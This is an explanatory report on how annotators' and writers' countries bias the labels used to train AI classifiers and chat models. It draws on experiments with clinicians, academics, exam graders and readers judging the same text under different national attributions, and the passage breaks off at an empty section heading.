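# Geographic and cultural bias in human annotation of text used to train AI systems

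## How text is labelled, and how a country can bias the label

Annotation means attaching labels to examples so that a computer program can learn from them. An annotator might mark a social media post as offensive or not offensive, or read two answers from a chatbot and pick the better one. Developers then train an AI system to make the same judgements on text that nobody has labelled. Annotators may be students, hired specialists, the researchers themselves, or crowdworkers on a website that pays by the task.

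A label depends on more than the text. An annotator may judge a post differently if they believe it comes from Nigeria than if they see it with no author attached. Annotators in Nigeria and Canada may also judge the same post differently because they grew up with different ideas of what is rude. Researchers studying geographic and cultural bias in annotation try to measure both effects and how much of a trained system's behaviour comes from them.

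Labels are used to train both classifiers and chat models. A classifier, such as a filter that flags hate speech, sorts text into categories, and it learns from posts that annotators have already sorted. A chat model learns partly from preference labels, which record which of two or more answers an annotator preferred. Developers use these labels to train a reward model, which scores new answers as the annotators would, and then adjust the chat model so that its answers score higher.

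### From instructions to a dataset

*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) reviews the public documentation of six families of chat model from five companies and outlines how a company collects preference labels. The development team decides what the model should learn, which in all six families is essentially to be helpful, harmless and truthful. The team then chooses the form of the judgement, writes guidelines, recruits and screens annotators, collects the labels while checking their quality, discards some and trains the model on the rest. Labelling for a classifier is much the same, except that annotators choose from a list of categories instead of comparing two answers.

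Early projects that described how they screened annotators required candidates to show that they could read closely, understand the guidelines, and match the development team's own ratings on test cases. Testing for agreement keeps out careless people, but it also keeps out careful people who judge differently from the developers, so it can narrow the range of views before labelling begins.

The last step is aggregation, which combines several annotators' labels for one item into a single label, usually by majority vote or averaging. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) points out that the major public preference datasets either have one annotator per comparison or collapse several opinions into one. HelpSteer2, a preference dataset with five annotators per answer, at first included only their mean scores. The individual scores were released later.

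Bias can enter at any of these steps. Cui, Huang and Adel (2025), in *Bias in, Bias out*, divide it by origin:

- Instruction bias comes from the design of the task. If the only choices are "positive", "negative" and "neutral", annotators have no way to record irony or mixed feelings.
- Annotator bias comes from the beliefs, habits and background of the people who label.
- Contextual and cultural bias comes from assuming one worldview or set of norms. "Polite" and "offensive" do not mean quite the same thing in every language or community.

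The three often act together. Cui and colleagues give the example of a homogeneous group of annotators labelling dialect under culturally narrow guidelines. Their division helps identify which part of a project to fix, but it does not separate the speaker's country from the annotator's, which is the distinction that matters for the experiments on country.

### The speaker's country, the annotator's country, and the match

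The speaker is whoever wrote or said the text. A speaker-origin effect is a change in the label caused by where the annotator believes the speaker is from, when the text stays the same. An annotator-origin effect is a difference between the labels that annotators from different countries give the same text. People often confuse these effects with the match, which is whether annotators treat speakers from their own country differently from speakers from elsewhere.

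An invented example shows why the match should have its own name. Researchers take mildly rude posts, randomly attribute each one to an Irish or Indian writer, and show them to equal numbers of annotators in both countries. The figures are the share of posts that annotators mark as offensive.

| | Attributed to an Irish writer | Attributed to an Indian writer |
|---|---|---|
| Irish annotators | 10% | 20% |
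| Indian annotators | 25% | 15% |

Indian annotators mark 20% of posts as offensive on average and Irish annotators 15%, an annotator-origin effect of 5 points. Averaged over both groups, the rate is 17.5% whether posts are attributed to Indian or Irish writers. But annotators mark 12.5% of posts attributed to a compatriot and 22.5% of posts attributed to a foreigner. A researcher who hired only Irish annotators would conclude that people are harsher on Indian writers, and one who hired only Indian annotators would conclude that people are harsher on Irish writers.

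Some evidence suggests that annotators are more accurate when they share the author's background, at least where a right answer exists. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares annotators' guesses about the emotion in a post with what the post's author reported. Annotators from the author's group did significantly better than outsiders. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey of bias in speech systems, cites studies in which people labelled recorded speakers from their own cultural background more accurately and did worse with accents they did not share. Written text has no accent, so the speech findings apply to it only in part, through dialect words, spelling and idiom.

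To study how a match between the annotator's country and the writer's country affects labels, researchers need annotators from each country to label text from every country. The English Perspectivist Irony Corpus, which *Hypernetworks for Perspectivist Adaptation* (2025) describes, comes close. It contains 3,000 pairs of posts and replies from Australia, India, Ireland, the United Kingdom and the United States, with 14,172 labels from 74 annotators, about 15 from each country. Researchers can compare how Indian and Irish annotators label the same reply. They cannot isolate the effect of the writer's country, because Indian and Irish users wrote different replies, and a difference in labels between the two sets could come from the writers' origin or from the content of the replies.

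Comparing annotators by origin in existing data can also mislead. Cui and colleagues measure the gap between a group of annotators and everyone else as the absolute difference between the group's average label and the average over the whole dataset. This works if each group labelled the same items or a random share of them. If Indian annotators received nastier posts, the formula would give a large gap even if they judged posts the same way as everyone else.

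### Error, bias and honest disagreement

Annotators often disagree, and dataset builders long treated all disagreement as noise to be removed by aggregating labels. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), a study of sexism detection in Arabic, reviews the case against this practice, including work showing that people's beliefs and identities shape what they consider offensive. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists three sources of disagreement: faults in the task or careless work, ambiguous text, and differences of perspective between annotators. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention, unclear guidelines or mistakes, and as signal when it arises because the task calls on personal beliefs and experience.

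The most careful version comes from Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, who borrow from the theory of measurement in psychology and survey research. They model a label as the outcome of a reading that all annotators share, plus four things that can pull an individual label away from it. Their examples are remarks that two annotators each judge twice for offensiveness:

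- Interpretation. "You're being ridiculous" is offensive to one annotator both times and harmless to the other both times. Each stands by the answer.
- Difficulty of the item. "Oh, that's just perfect" could be sincere or sarcastic, and neither annotator gives the same answer twice.
- A stable tendency of the annotator. Both think the sarcasm in "Whatever you say, boss" is offensive, but one of them regularly fails to notice it.
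- A momentary lapse. Both think "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard" is acceptable, and one of them, tired or distracted, marks it offensive once.

This model has no separate term for country, but country could enter it in two places. Annotators from one country may share an interpretation, such as a common idea of what counts as an insult, or a blind spot, such as missing sarcasm in a dialect they rarely hear. Both can produce the same labels, so to tell them apart, a researcher has to ask whether the annotators would stand by their answers after a second look.

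Chew and colleagues analysed data in which four annotators labelled 500 sentence pairs, deciding whether one sentence followed from the other, and explained their choices. Two months later, the annotators judged the explanations again without knowing who had written them. When the researchers counted any departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied more between items (a standard deviation of 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30). When they counted only labels that the annotators themselves later rejected, errors varied more between annotators (1.19) than between items (0.05). In this data, the main source of variation therefore depended on how the researchers defined an error. Four people are too few to estimate how much annotators vary in general, and the results may not apply to judgements of offensiveness.

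Plain error seems to account for a minority of the disagreements between annotators in preference data. Xu and colleagues report an analysis of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of examples. Fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure mistakes.

Random error, bias and legitimate disagreement are different things. Random error scatters labels in both directions, and it shrinks as more people label each item. Bias pushes labels the same way for a whole group of texts or annotators, and more labels from the same source do not reduce it. Legitimate disagreement occurs when careful people differ on a question with no single right answer. An annotator-origin effect may be only legitimate disagreement. Whether it is also bias depends on what the labels are for. If a filter is meant for users in India and every annotator lives in Ohio,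 the labels are a skewed measure of what the users find offensive, however conscientious the annotators are.

A speaker-origin effect distorts the label or not depending on whether the speaker's origin bears on the text's meaning. This is true even though the effect looks more obviously like prejudice, since the text has not changed. Cui and colleagues describe a phrase that is friendly in African-American Vernacular English but that annotators unfamiliar with the dialect often mark as hateful. An annotator who knows where the speaker comes from could read that phrase more accurately.

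A further distinction, which applies alongside the others, is between a difference of judgement and a lapse of attention. An annotator may label a foreign speaker's post differently because they read it properly but value it differently, or because they do not read it closely. For example, an annotator might normally flag 90% of offensive posts and 10% of harmless ones. If a foreign source label (a line next to the post that names its country) makes this person harsher, both figures rise, perhaps to 95% and 20%. If it instead makes the person skip reading one post in five and label it by coin flip, the figures become 82% and 18%. On an even mix of offensive and harmless posts, the overall share flagged then stays at 50%, so an average over all posts would not reveal the problem.

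The problem is worse if the annotator answers "not offensive" for every unread post. The figures then fall to 72% and 8%, which looks the same as leniency towards foreigners. Researchers cannot tell the two apart from the labels alone, so they need a separate measure of attention, such as reading time or a memory test. Inattention is also a bias, rather than just random error, if it affects posts by foreign speakers more often than posts by compatriots.

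### Measuring the speaker-origin effect

Annotators label each text as offensive (1) or not offensive (0). Y(c) is the label an annotator gives a text when the researcher attributes it to country c, and Y(0) is the label the same annotator would give the same text if no source were named. The speaker-origin effect for country c is the average of Y(c) − Y(0) over annotators and texts.

Nobody can observe both halves of that subtraction for the same reading, because an annotator meets a post for the first time only once, either with the source or without it. Statisticians call Y(c) and Y(0) potential outcomes. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025) explain in *Causal Inference* that one of the two is always missing, so the effect on an individual cannot be estimated without strong assumptions. The average effect can be estimated if annotators are assigned at random to see the source label or not.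 The two groups then will not differ systematically in strictness, mood or politics, so the control group, which reads the texts without a source, supplies the missing average. If the control group marks 34% of posts as offensive and the group that sees "written in country c" marks 40%, the estimated speaker-origin effect is 6 percentage points.

Researchers could ask the same person to label a post before and after learning the writer's nationality. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (2023) uses a similar method for recordings that combine several channels, such as speech and video. Annotators label a clip from one channel, then are given the other and say whether their answer changes, while a separate annotator goes through the channels in the opposite order. This method shows how each person's answer changes, which random assignment cannot. It is less reliable for a sensitive subject like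 national origin, because an annotator who has called a post harmless and then learns that a foreigner wrote it can guess the purpose of the study and may stick to the first answer to avoid looking prejudiced.

Random assignment rests on assumptions, and Wang and colleagues set out two that matter here. First, the treatment must be one well-defined thing, but "attributed to India" could mean a flag, a name, a sentence of biography or a location tag, each with its own effect. Second, one unit's treatment must not affect another's outcome. This condition fails if an annotator who has seen ten posts with foreign flags reads the eleventh, which has none, with nationality in mind.

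Y(0), the control, is the label annotators give when no source is stated, but they may still guess a country from place names or spelling. Stating any source, even the annotator's own country, might also change how people read the text. An experiment can separate the effect of seeing a source from the effect of seeing a foreign one by including the annotator's home country as a value of c.

### What a majority vote can remove

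Aggregating labels greatly reduces the errors annotators make independently, but not the errors they share. Suppose five annotators label each post as offensive or not, each is wrong on 20% of posts, and their mistakes are independent. The majority label is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong. The chance that exactly three are wrong is 10 × 0.2³ × 0.8², or 5.1%. For exactly four it is 0.6%, and for all five 0.03%. The total is about 5.8%, compared with 20% for a single annotator. With fifteen annotators, it would fall to about 0.4%.

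Now suppose that all five annotators come from the same place and misread the same 20% of posts, perhaps because those posts contain an idiom none of them knows. All five vote for the same wrong answer on those posts, so the majority is wrong on 20% of posts. The error rate would be the same with fifteen such annotators, or five hundred.

Dataset builders often check quality by measuring how much annotators agree beyond chance, using a statistic such as Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example with independent errors, any two annotators agree on 68% of posts, so kappa is only 0.36 if half the posts are truly offensive. The annotators who share a misreading always agree, so their kappa is 1. A dataset builder who chose between the two datasets by agreement would therefore pick the one with more than three times as many wrong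 labels.

*Minority Reports* (2025), a study of image labelling, offers a method for choosing the smallest number of annotators that keeps the chance of a wrong majority below a set threshold. In simulations, the method needed 35% fewer repeat labels and still reproduced the original majority labels almost exactly. But the study measured success against those majority labels, so a mistake that most annotators shared would count as correct.

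The same arithmetic explains why majority voting loses minority opinions. Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators, 80% from one group and 20% from another, with five labels for each of 500 items. The two groups held different true opinions on some items. As the share of those items grew, majority voting and four more elaborate aggregation methods continued to recover the larger group's opinion but became steadily worse at recovering the smaller group's. This is to be expected, because when a fifth of the annotators belong to the minority, they outnumber the others on a panel of five about 6% of the time. Ivey and colleagues' own method, which needs to know each annotator's group, estimates a separate answer for each group and recovers most of both.

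### How often papers say where annotators come from

Information about annotators' countries is mostly missing. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) examined papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the main conferences and leading journal of natural language processing, the field that builds AI systems for text. They searched titles and abstracts for 34 terms such as "crowdsourcing" and "human evaluation", and ended up with 1,603 papers describing 2,667 annotation tasks. They used a language model to extract the details of each task. On a test set of 41 papers that people had coded by hand, the model matched the agreed answers about as well as two human coders matched each other.

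The papers gave the annotators' country of residence for 371 of the 2,667 tasks (14%) and their country of origin for 60 (2%).

| Share of tasks that report | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
| Country of origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |
| Education | 22.2% | 47.0% |

The rise in reporting where annotators live is small enough to be chance. The rise for education shows that reporting can improve quickly when researchers think a detail matters. Across the whole period, papers described how they recruited annotators for 90% of tasks, so researchers already routinely report something about annotators.

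The true figures for country are probably even lower, because the coding rules counted indirect hints, such as a mention of staff at an American university, as reporting residence, and the search terms favoured papers that featured annotation prominently. The 14% is also approximate, because country of residence was one of the harder details to code consistently. Papers on subjective topics such as hate speech and sentiment, where an annotator's background matters most, did not report their methods more fully overall than the rest.

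Few papers preserved annotators' disagreements in their labels. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found that 336 tasks used majority voting, while 14 stored labels as a distribution of opinions. For about three quarters of tasks, the papers described no procedure for resolving disagreements, but this category includes tasks that used simple averaging or had only one annotator per item.

Companies that build chat models have become less open about their annotators over the same years. Chalkidis found that a few early projects described theirs, typically groups of 30 to 40 people who were mostly under 35 and highly educated. One project's annotators were based in the United States, and another's were mainly in the United States and Southeast Asia. The survey runs to August 2025, and the documentation for the recent models it covers contained no information about who the annotators were.

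## The same text attributed to writers from different countries

Researchers in medicine, economics and communication have measured how a writer's country affects judgments of a text by changing or hiding the country on medical abstracts, exam answers, press releases and college applications. The judges were clinicians, academics, university graders and members of the public rather than annotators, and nobody collected their answers to train an AI system.

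The designs carry over to annotation, as does the basic finding that a line about the writer's country can sometimes change a judgement by itself. The size of the effect does not, because the tasks differ. A clinician who scores an abstract for relevance draws on professional training and answers a question about their own work, while an annotator may label hundreds of short posts against written guidelines for a fee per task. Only experiments that show annotators a line about the writer's country can measure the effect in a labelled dataset.

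### English clinicians who rated each abstract twice

Harris, Marti and colleagues (2017), in *Explicit Bias Toward High-Income-Country Research*, asked clinicians in England to rate four abstracts, the summaries that open medical papers. The topics were tuberculosis treatment, HIV services for mothers and children, a cholesterol-lowering drug, and methadone for drug addiction. A month later the clinicians rated the same abstracts again, but the researchers had switched the universities named on them without telling the clinicians. An abstract first attributed to Harvard in the US or Freiburg in Germany was now attributed to Addis Ababa in Ethiopia or Mzuzu in Malawi, or the other way round. The clinicians believed they were taking part in a speed-reading survey, and 347 of them completed both rounds.

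They scored each abstract from 0 to 100 on three questions. *The role of geographic bias in knowledge diffusion* (Skopec, Issa and colleagues, 2020), a review that Harris co-wrote, gives the average gap between the scores for the same abstract with a rich-country and a poor-country source.

| Question | Rich-country score minus poor-country score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How strong is the evidence? | 1.35 | −0.06 to 2.76 |
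| How relevant is it to you? | 4.50 | 3.16 to 5.83 |
| Would you recommend it to a colleague? | 3.05 | 1.77 to 4.33 |

The gaps for relevance and recommendation are clearly above zero, but the gap for strength could be zero. All three are small. A clinician who gave the Malawian version 60 for relevance would, on average, give the Harvard version 64.5.

Smith (2017), in *Strong evidence of bias against research from low income countries*, gives a much larger gap of around 25% in relevance and recommendation. That cannot be the overall result, because a 4.5-point gap in relevance would be 25% only if the average score were about 18. According to Reuters Health's *Physicians may be biased against research from poor nations*, 25% was the largest single difference in the study, for the relevance of the cholesterol drug trial. The effect varied by abstract. The blog Healthcare Economist reports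 that a rich-country source raised relevance scores for three of the four abstracts and made no significant difference to the strength scores of three.

The experiment used a crossover design, in which every participant receives both treatments and the order varies at random. A clinician's score for one abstract can be written as

score = a + b × S + e

where a is that clinician's settled opinion of that abstract, S is 1 for a rich-country source and 0 for a poor-country one, b is the effect of the source, and e is whatever changes from one day to the next. Subtracting the poor-country score from the rich-country score removes a. What remains is b plus the difference between two daily errors, so it no longer matters that some clinicians are strict and others generous, or that some care about tuberculosis and others do not. Varying the order also deals with drift. If everybody scores more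 harshly in the second round, this lowers the rich-country scores of some clinicians and the poor-country scores of others, and it cancels out.

Having each person score an abstract under both sources makes the estimate much more precise. Suppose scores for an abstract vary between people with a standard deviation of 25 points. If 347 clinicians gave one score each, half of them seeing a rich-country source and half a poor-country one, the margin of error on the gap would be about 5.3 points, too wide to detect a 4.5-point effect. If each clinician instead gave two scores, one for each source, and the two had a correlation of 0.7, the margin would be about 2.0 points.

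The month's wait and the cover story made it harder for clinicians to guess the purpose of the study. When the researchers asked, only three clinicians mentioned a change in the abstracts, though others may have suspected something and not said so. As a check, some abstracts came from Oxford in both rounds, and Smith reports that their scores did not differ. A more serious concern is that more than a third of the 551 clinicians who finished the first round never returned. They may have been more or less biased than those who did, although their absence does not create a gap between the two scores of those who stayed.

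### A weaker result among American academics

Two years earlier, Harris, Macinko and colleagues (2015) had tried a simpler version with US public health academics in *Does a research article's country of origin affect perception of its quality*. They invited 9,421 faculty members to what they presented as a speed-reading survey, and 899 completed it, a response rate they give as 9.8%. Each academic read four abstracts once. For a random half of the academics, the researchers attributed two abstracts to sources in Britain and Germany and the other two to sources in Malawi and Ethiopia. They reversed the sources for the rest. The academics rated, from 1 to 10, the strength of the evidence and how likely they were to recommend the abstract to a colleague.

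The source made no significant difference to any of the strength ratings. The average ratings for recommending were:

| Abstract | Rich-country source | Poor-country source |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial of a health service | 5.14 | 5.38 |
| Survey-type study of a health service | 4.50 | 4.56 |
| Randomised trial of a drug | 6.05 | 5.68 |
| Survey-type study of a drug | 3.79 | 3.96 |

Only the gap for the drug trial was statistically significant. The odds of a higher rating were 28% greater when the trial was attributed to Britain than when it was attributed to Malawi (odds ratio 1.28, interval 1.02 to 1.62). The other three abstracts received slightly higher ratings when attributed to a poor country. Across all four abstracts, the average rating was 4.87 with a rich-country source and 4.90 with a poor-country one.

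There are two reasons to doubt even the single positive result. Harris and colleagues made eight comparisons, two for each abstract. Even if the source had no effect, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be between 19% and 34%, depending on how strongly the answers to the two questions were correlated. The academics who saw the drug trial with a British source also gave higher average ratings to two of the other abstracts, both of which they saw attributed to poor countries. They may have been a slightly more generous group, a problem that a crossover design avoids.

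However, the largest effect among the English clinicians also came from the abstract of a drug trial, which would be less likely if the effects were due to chance alone.

Differences in precision partly explain why the clinicians showed a clearer effect. The 2015 survey was large enough to detect a gap of about 0.35 on its scale for a single abstract. The clinicians' gap on the same question, 3.05 points out of 100, equals only about 0.27 on that scale, so the survey could easily have missed a gap of that size in any one abstract. But pooling the four abstracts gives a more precise estimate, and the pooled gap is close to zero, so lack of precision cannot fully explain the difference.

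The wording of the questions explains some of the remaining difference, since the clinicians' biggest gap was on relevance, which the academics never rated. But both groups were asked about recommending, and their results still differed. The remaining explanation is a difference between the two groups of readers. Ninety per cent of the academics served as peer reviewers for journals, and Harris and colleagues chose them as a best case because they had a lot of practice in judging methods. They were also the one in ten who replied. Practising clinicians may rely more on the source when they decide what to recommend, although neither experiment compared the two professions directly.

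Later evidence is closer to the American result. *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review* covers a broader range of disciplines, including the social and health sciences, and reports weak evidence of such bias.

### Country, prestige or useful information

Harvard and Mzuzu University differ in prestige as well as country. Skopec and colleagues point out that many readers associate Harvard with good research whether or not they think about the US. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to vary country and prestige independently, for instance by including an obscure American college.

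The researchers in the clinician experiment also varied the journal, attributing abstracts either to the famous *New England Journal of Medicine* or to the little-known *Journal of Community Medicine and Health Education*. This made no difference to the scores, which hints that readers might ignore a university's prestige too, though they might not.

Evidence from computer science points the other way. Skopec and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment by Tomkins and co-authors at a conference that received 500 papers. Two reviewers of each paper could see who had written it and two could not, and the blinded reviews were used to estimate the paper's quality. Among papers of equal estimated quality, the odds of a favourable verdict from a reviewer who could see the names were 1.58 times as high for papers from a top-50 university (interval 1.09 to 2.29). The odds ratio was 1.01 (0.66 to 1.55)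 for papers from the US and 1.15 (0.71 to 1.86) for papers from the reviewer's own country. University prestige seems to have affected the verdicts, but the experiment detected no clear effect of country. The intervals for country are wide, though, and 45 of the 50 top universities are in rich countries, so country could explain some of the apparent effect of prestige.

Another objection is that the effect is real but is not prejudice. Walter Kukull, an epidemiologist at the University of Washington, told Reuters Health that reviewers may doubt whether a team in a poor country had the resources or expertise to carry out the study described. On this view, reviewers who consider the source are using evidence about the research and making a "purposeful judgment". Kukull also suspected that reviewers would have shown less bias with full papers than with abstracts, since full papers contain more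 information.

The results fit this objection fairly well, but they fit prejudice just as well. An abstract contains most of what a reader needs to rate the strength of the evidence, such as the type of study, and the source hardly affected those ratings. But a clinician in Leeds could reasonably think that a trial in Malawi, with different patients and a different health system, is less relevant to their own patients. According to Smith, the researchers' own explanation is that strength has well-known criteria, which leave less room for unconscious bias. Vague questions allow more prejudice but also make outside information more useful, so the scores alone cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

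Offensiveness is more like relevance than strength in that annotators have no agreed checklist for judging it. So if a source label changes their answers at all, it is likely to do so on ambiguous posts.

### Favouring compatriots or penalising foreigners

The clinicians never rated the switched abstracts without a source, so the gap of 4.5 points could be a bonus for Harvard and Freiburg, a penalty for Addis Ababa and Mzuzu, or some of each. The experiment also could not test whether people favour their own country, because none of the four switched sources was English.

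Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh (2016), in *Endophilia or Exophobia*, solved both problems with exams at the business school of Maastricht University in the Netherlands, where all teaching is in English and many of the students and staff are German or Dutch. They use "endophilia" to mean favouring one's own group and "exophobia" to mean penalising others. Most studies of discrimination measure only the gap between two groups, so they cannot distinguish favouritism from penalisation.

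An invented example in marks out of 100 shows why. German and Dutch students write equally good exams, and a German grader marks them.

| | German students | Dutch students | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names hidden | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Names visible, grader favours Germans | 74 | 70 | 4 |
| Names visible, grader penalises the Dutch | 70 | 66 | 4 |
| Names visible, grader does both | 72 | 68 | 4 |

If every exam has a name on it, a researcher sees a gap of four marks in all three cases. The researcher can tell the cases apart by comparing named exams with nameless ones. Favouritism is the rise in compatriots' marks when names appear, and the penalty is the fall in other students' marks. The method still works if one nationality writes better exams, because it compares German students only with other German students, and Dutch students only with other Dutch students.

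In June 2012, exam supervisors put yellow sheets on the desks in the first three rows of each block, telling students to write their ID number but not their name. The university had already assigned the seats in a way that mixed newer and older students within rows, and the two groups had similar earlier grades. The data cover 9,330 answers marked by 42 graders, from 1,495 exams in 25 courses.

Students of the grader's own nationality whose names were visible scored 0.165 standard deviations higher than comparable students whose names were hidden (p = 0.033), enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to the 57th. Students of other nationalities scored 0.028 standard deviations higher when their names were visible, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.546). Feld and colleagues conclude that the graders favoured their own nationality but did not discriminate against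 others.

The favouritism estimate is imprecise. Its p-value implies that the data are compatible with an effect anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.32 standard deviations. The penalty estimate is more precise, and a penalty much above 0.06 would be hard to reconcile with the data. Both estimates may understate the effect of knowing a student's nationality. In a test, nine staff members recognised German and Dutch names as such only about 65% of the time. Nearly a fifth of the students whose yellow sheets told them to omit their names wrote them anyway, and the analysis still counts these students as nameless because it compares students by the instruction they received.

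The argument depends on graders treating a nameless exam neutrally, which they might not have done. Some could have looked up the ID numbers, but the favouritism estimate barely changes, to 0.151, when the analysis includes only graders who said they did not. Graders annoyed by a missing name might also have marked those exams down, which would make named compatriots look favoured. If so, the estimate should fall when annoyed graders are left out. Leaving out the four who admitted annoyance, of the 33 who answered a survey, raises it to 0.255.

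The more interesting threat to the experiment is that graders may guess the nationality of a nameless exam's author. Suppose half the class are the grader's compatriots, and the grader deducts four marks from foreigners but adds none for compatriots. Given a nameless exam, the grader might assume an even chance that the author is foreign and deduct two marks. Named compatriots would then score two marks more than nameless students, and named foreigners two marks less. The experiment would show equal favouritism and penalty, even though the grader only penalised foreigners.

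Let e be the true favouritism, x the true penalty and p the share of compatriots in the class. A grader who guesses in this way produces a measured favouritism of (1 − p)(e + x) and a measured penalty of p(e + x), so only their sum is correct. The ratio of the two measurements should then equal the ratio of foreigners to compatriots. Feld and colleagues tested this prediction for nationality and rejected it with a p-value of 0.053. They call this very strong evidence against fully rational guessing, which overstates a result that just misses the usual 0.05 threshold. Their more useful calculation assumes that only some graders guess, and it finds that the favouritism remains statistically significant as long as no more than about half of them do.

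Smaller comparisons within the data suggest when names matter most:

- Graders favoured compatriots they had not taught (0.280) and showed no clear favouritism towards those they had (0.060, p = 0.583). The difference between taught and untaught students was not itself significant.
- Favouritism appeared in exams with little mathematics (0.255) and not in mathematical ones (−0.030), as one would expect if names influence marks mainly where an answer is open to interpretation.
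- Instructors with the worst student evaluations favoured compatriots by 0.334, and those with the best did not favour them at all.

Like the graders who showed favouritism, annotators of social media posts do not know the writers and deal with ambiguous text. The mathematics result calls for some caution, however, because foreign students in the same exams gained from having their names visible, which nobody had predicted.

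The Dutch results are also evidence against graders using nationality as a clue to quality. Dutch students at the school had a reputation for working less hard than Germans, and they did get lower grades. A grader relying on that reputation would give a lower grade to an exam with a Dutch name on it. Dutch graders gave their compatriots grades 0.185 standard deviations higher when they saw the name, though the result in this smaller group is only suggestive (p = 0.071).

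In a dataset of offensive posts, annotators who penalise foreigners would flag harmless foreign posts, and a filter trained on their labels would remove too many of them. Annotators who favour compatriots would instead let rude domestic posts through, which would harm the people those posts are aimed at. A developer cannot distinguish these two biases with an experiment that compares only domestic and foreign source labels.

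### Suspecting foreign applicants of using AI

*Nationality, Race, and Ethnicity Biases in and Consequences of Detecting AI-Generated Self-Presentations* (Chu, Men and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment, one whose plan was recorded in advance, with a nationally representative sample of 644 people in the US. Participants read personal statements from college applications and judged whether the applicants had used AI. The researchers varied the writing style and what participants learned about the applicant's race, ethnicity and nationality.

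Style had the largest effect on readers' suspicion, but they were also more likely to suspect international students than domestic ones, especially if the statement contained features that sounded like AI. The effects of nationality and ethnicity were not simply additive, since readers suspected Asian and Hispanic applicants more when the application described them as domestic students. A single "foreign-sounding writer" condition would have mixed these effects. Studies that use names to signal nationality run the same risk, because a name like Nguyen or García may suggest a domestic ethnic group as readily as a foreign country.

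Readers who attributed a statement to AI rated it lower in quality and authenticity, and the applicant as less competent, sociable and moral and less likely to succeed.

A similar experiment gives some idea of the size of the nationality effect. In *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024) showed 272 US adults four press releases, each apparently by a different freelance writer. Two writers had East Asian names, such as "Jun Liu", and photos of East Asian people. The other two had names such as "Brett Larsen" and photos of white men. People had written all the press releases, but the researchers edited half of them to sound more like AI by adding wordy phrases and rare synonyms, such as changing "friendly villagers" to "affable villagers".

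Participants suspected AI in 42.0% of cases when the writer appeared East Asian and in 35.1% when the writer appeared to be a white American. The 6.9-point gap was statistically significant in a simple comparison (p = 0.029) but not in a fuller model that included writing style (p = 0.261). Every participant saw both styles under both kinds of name, so style should not account for the gap. The fuller model also allowed the effect of nationality to differ by style. In such a model, the nationality figure often describes only one of the styles, so it rests on less data. The gap is probably real but poorly measured.

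In a separate experiment with other participants, Kadoma and colleagues found that readers suspected men more than women (42.2% versus 35.3%), a gap the same size as the one for foreign writers. In another experiment, they found no significant difference between Black and white writers. They had expected readers to suspect men more because people associate men with technology, and foreigners more because people assume they need help with English. If those explanations are right, similar gaps can come from quite different stereotypes.

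Suspicion differed by the writer's apparent nationality, but ratings of quality and willingness to hire did not. Willingness to hire fell from about 75 out of 100 among the least suspicious readers to about 40 among the most suspicious. If seven more readers in every hundred become suspicious of a foreign writer, and each lowers their score by the full 35 points, the average drops by about 2.4 points, a change that an experiment with 272 people could easily miss.

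Chu's team later planned to test a remedy. McVerry's *Nudging biases out of AI-created content* describes a design in which some readers, before judging who or what wrote the text, see a short note saying that people from all social and cultural groups use AI. A project that has to show annotators where a writer comes from could try a similar note in its guidelines, with a control group that does not see it.

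## Whether people attend less closely to foreign speakers

Harris's clinicians and Feld's exam graders may have read some people's work more closely than others', but neither experiment measured this. An annotator who has nothing against foreigners could still produce biased labels by skimming their posts.

Suppose annotators label 100 posts from their own country and 100 from abroad, and ten posts in each set are offensive. They judge a post correctly when they read it closely and mark it inoffensive when they don't. If they read 90% of the home posts closely and 70% of the foreign ones, they flag, on average, nine offensive posts from home and seven from abroad. A filter trained on these labels could learn to be lenient with text that looks foreign, even though the annotators weren't acting out of hostility.

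Actual hostility toward foreign speakers could hide the gap. If the same annotators also wrongly flagged two of the harmless foreign posts, they would flag nine posts from each set, even though the foreign set would contain five wrong labels and the home set one.

A majority vote would narrow the gap if the lapses were independent. With five annotators per post, the vote would flag 9.9 of the ten offensive home posts and 8.4 of the foreign ones. Averaging the labels would leave the gap unchanged.

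### Speech from native and non-native speakers

The best-known evidence that people take in less detail from foreigners is Lev-Ari and Keysar's *Less detailed representation of non-native language* (2012). Their explanation is that non-native speakers' words are a less reliable guide to what they mean, so a listener who expects this may remember the gist but not the exact wording, even without disliking the speaker.

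In the first experiment, people listened to a story, and the researchers tested whether they could detect a change to one of its words. Listeners were worse at this when the speaker was non-native.

The second experiment counts against an obvious alternative explanation, that an accent is harder to hear. Above a certain level of working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind while using it, people with more of it were worse at detecting changes. If unclear sound were the whole problem, extra capacity should have helped, or at least done no harm. However, the pattern appeared only above a threshold, which makes it less convincing than a steady trend would be. Lev-Ari (2015), in *Comprehending non-native speakers*, argues that listeners put mental effort into adjusting to a non-native speaker, relying more on context and extracting less from the words, and reports an eye-tracking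 study in support.

Lev-Ari, Ho and Keysar (2018) built on the same idea in *The unforeseen consequences of interacting with non-native speakers* and found that listening to non-native speakers changes how people access words in general. Both follow-ups share an author with the original, so neither is an independent replication.

The explanation also concerns a writer's skill in the language, not their nationality, so it doesn't suggest that an American annotator would skim a post by an Irish writer. It shouldn't apply to an Indian or Nigerian writer who grew up speaking English either, unless the annotator assumes they didn't.

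### The same recordings with different labels

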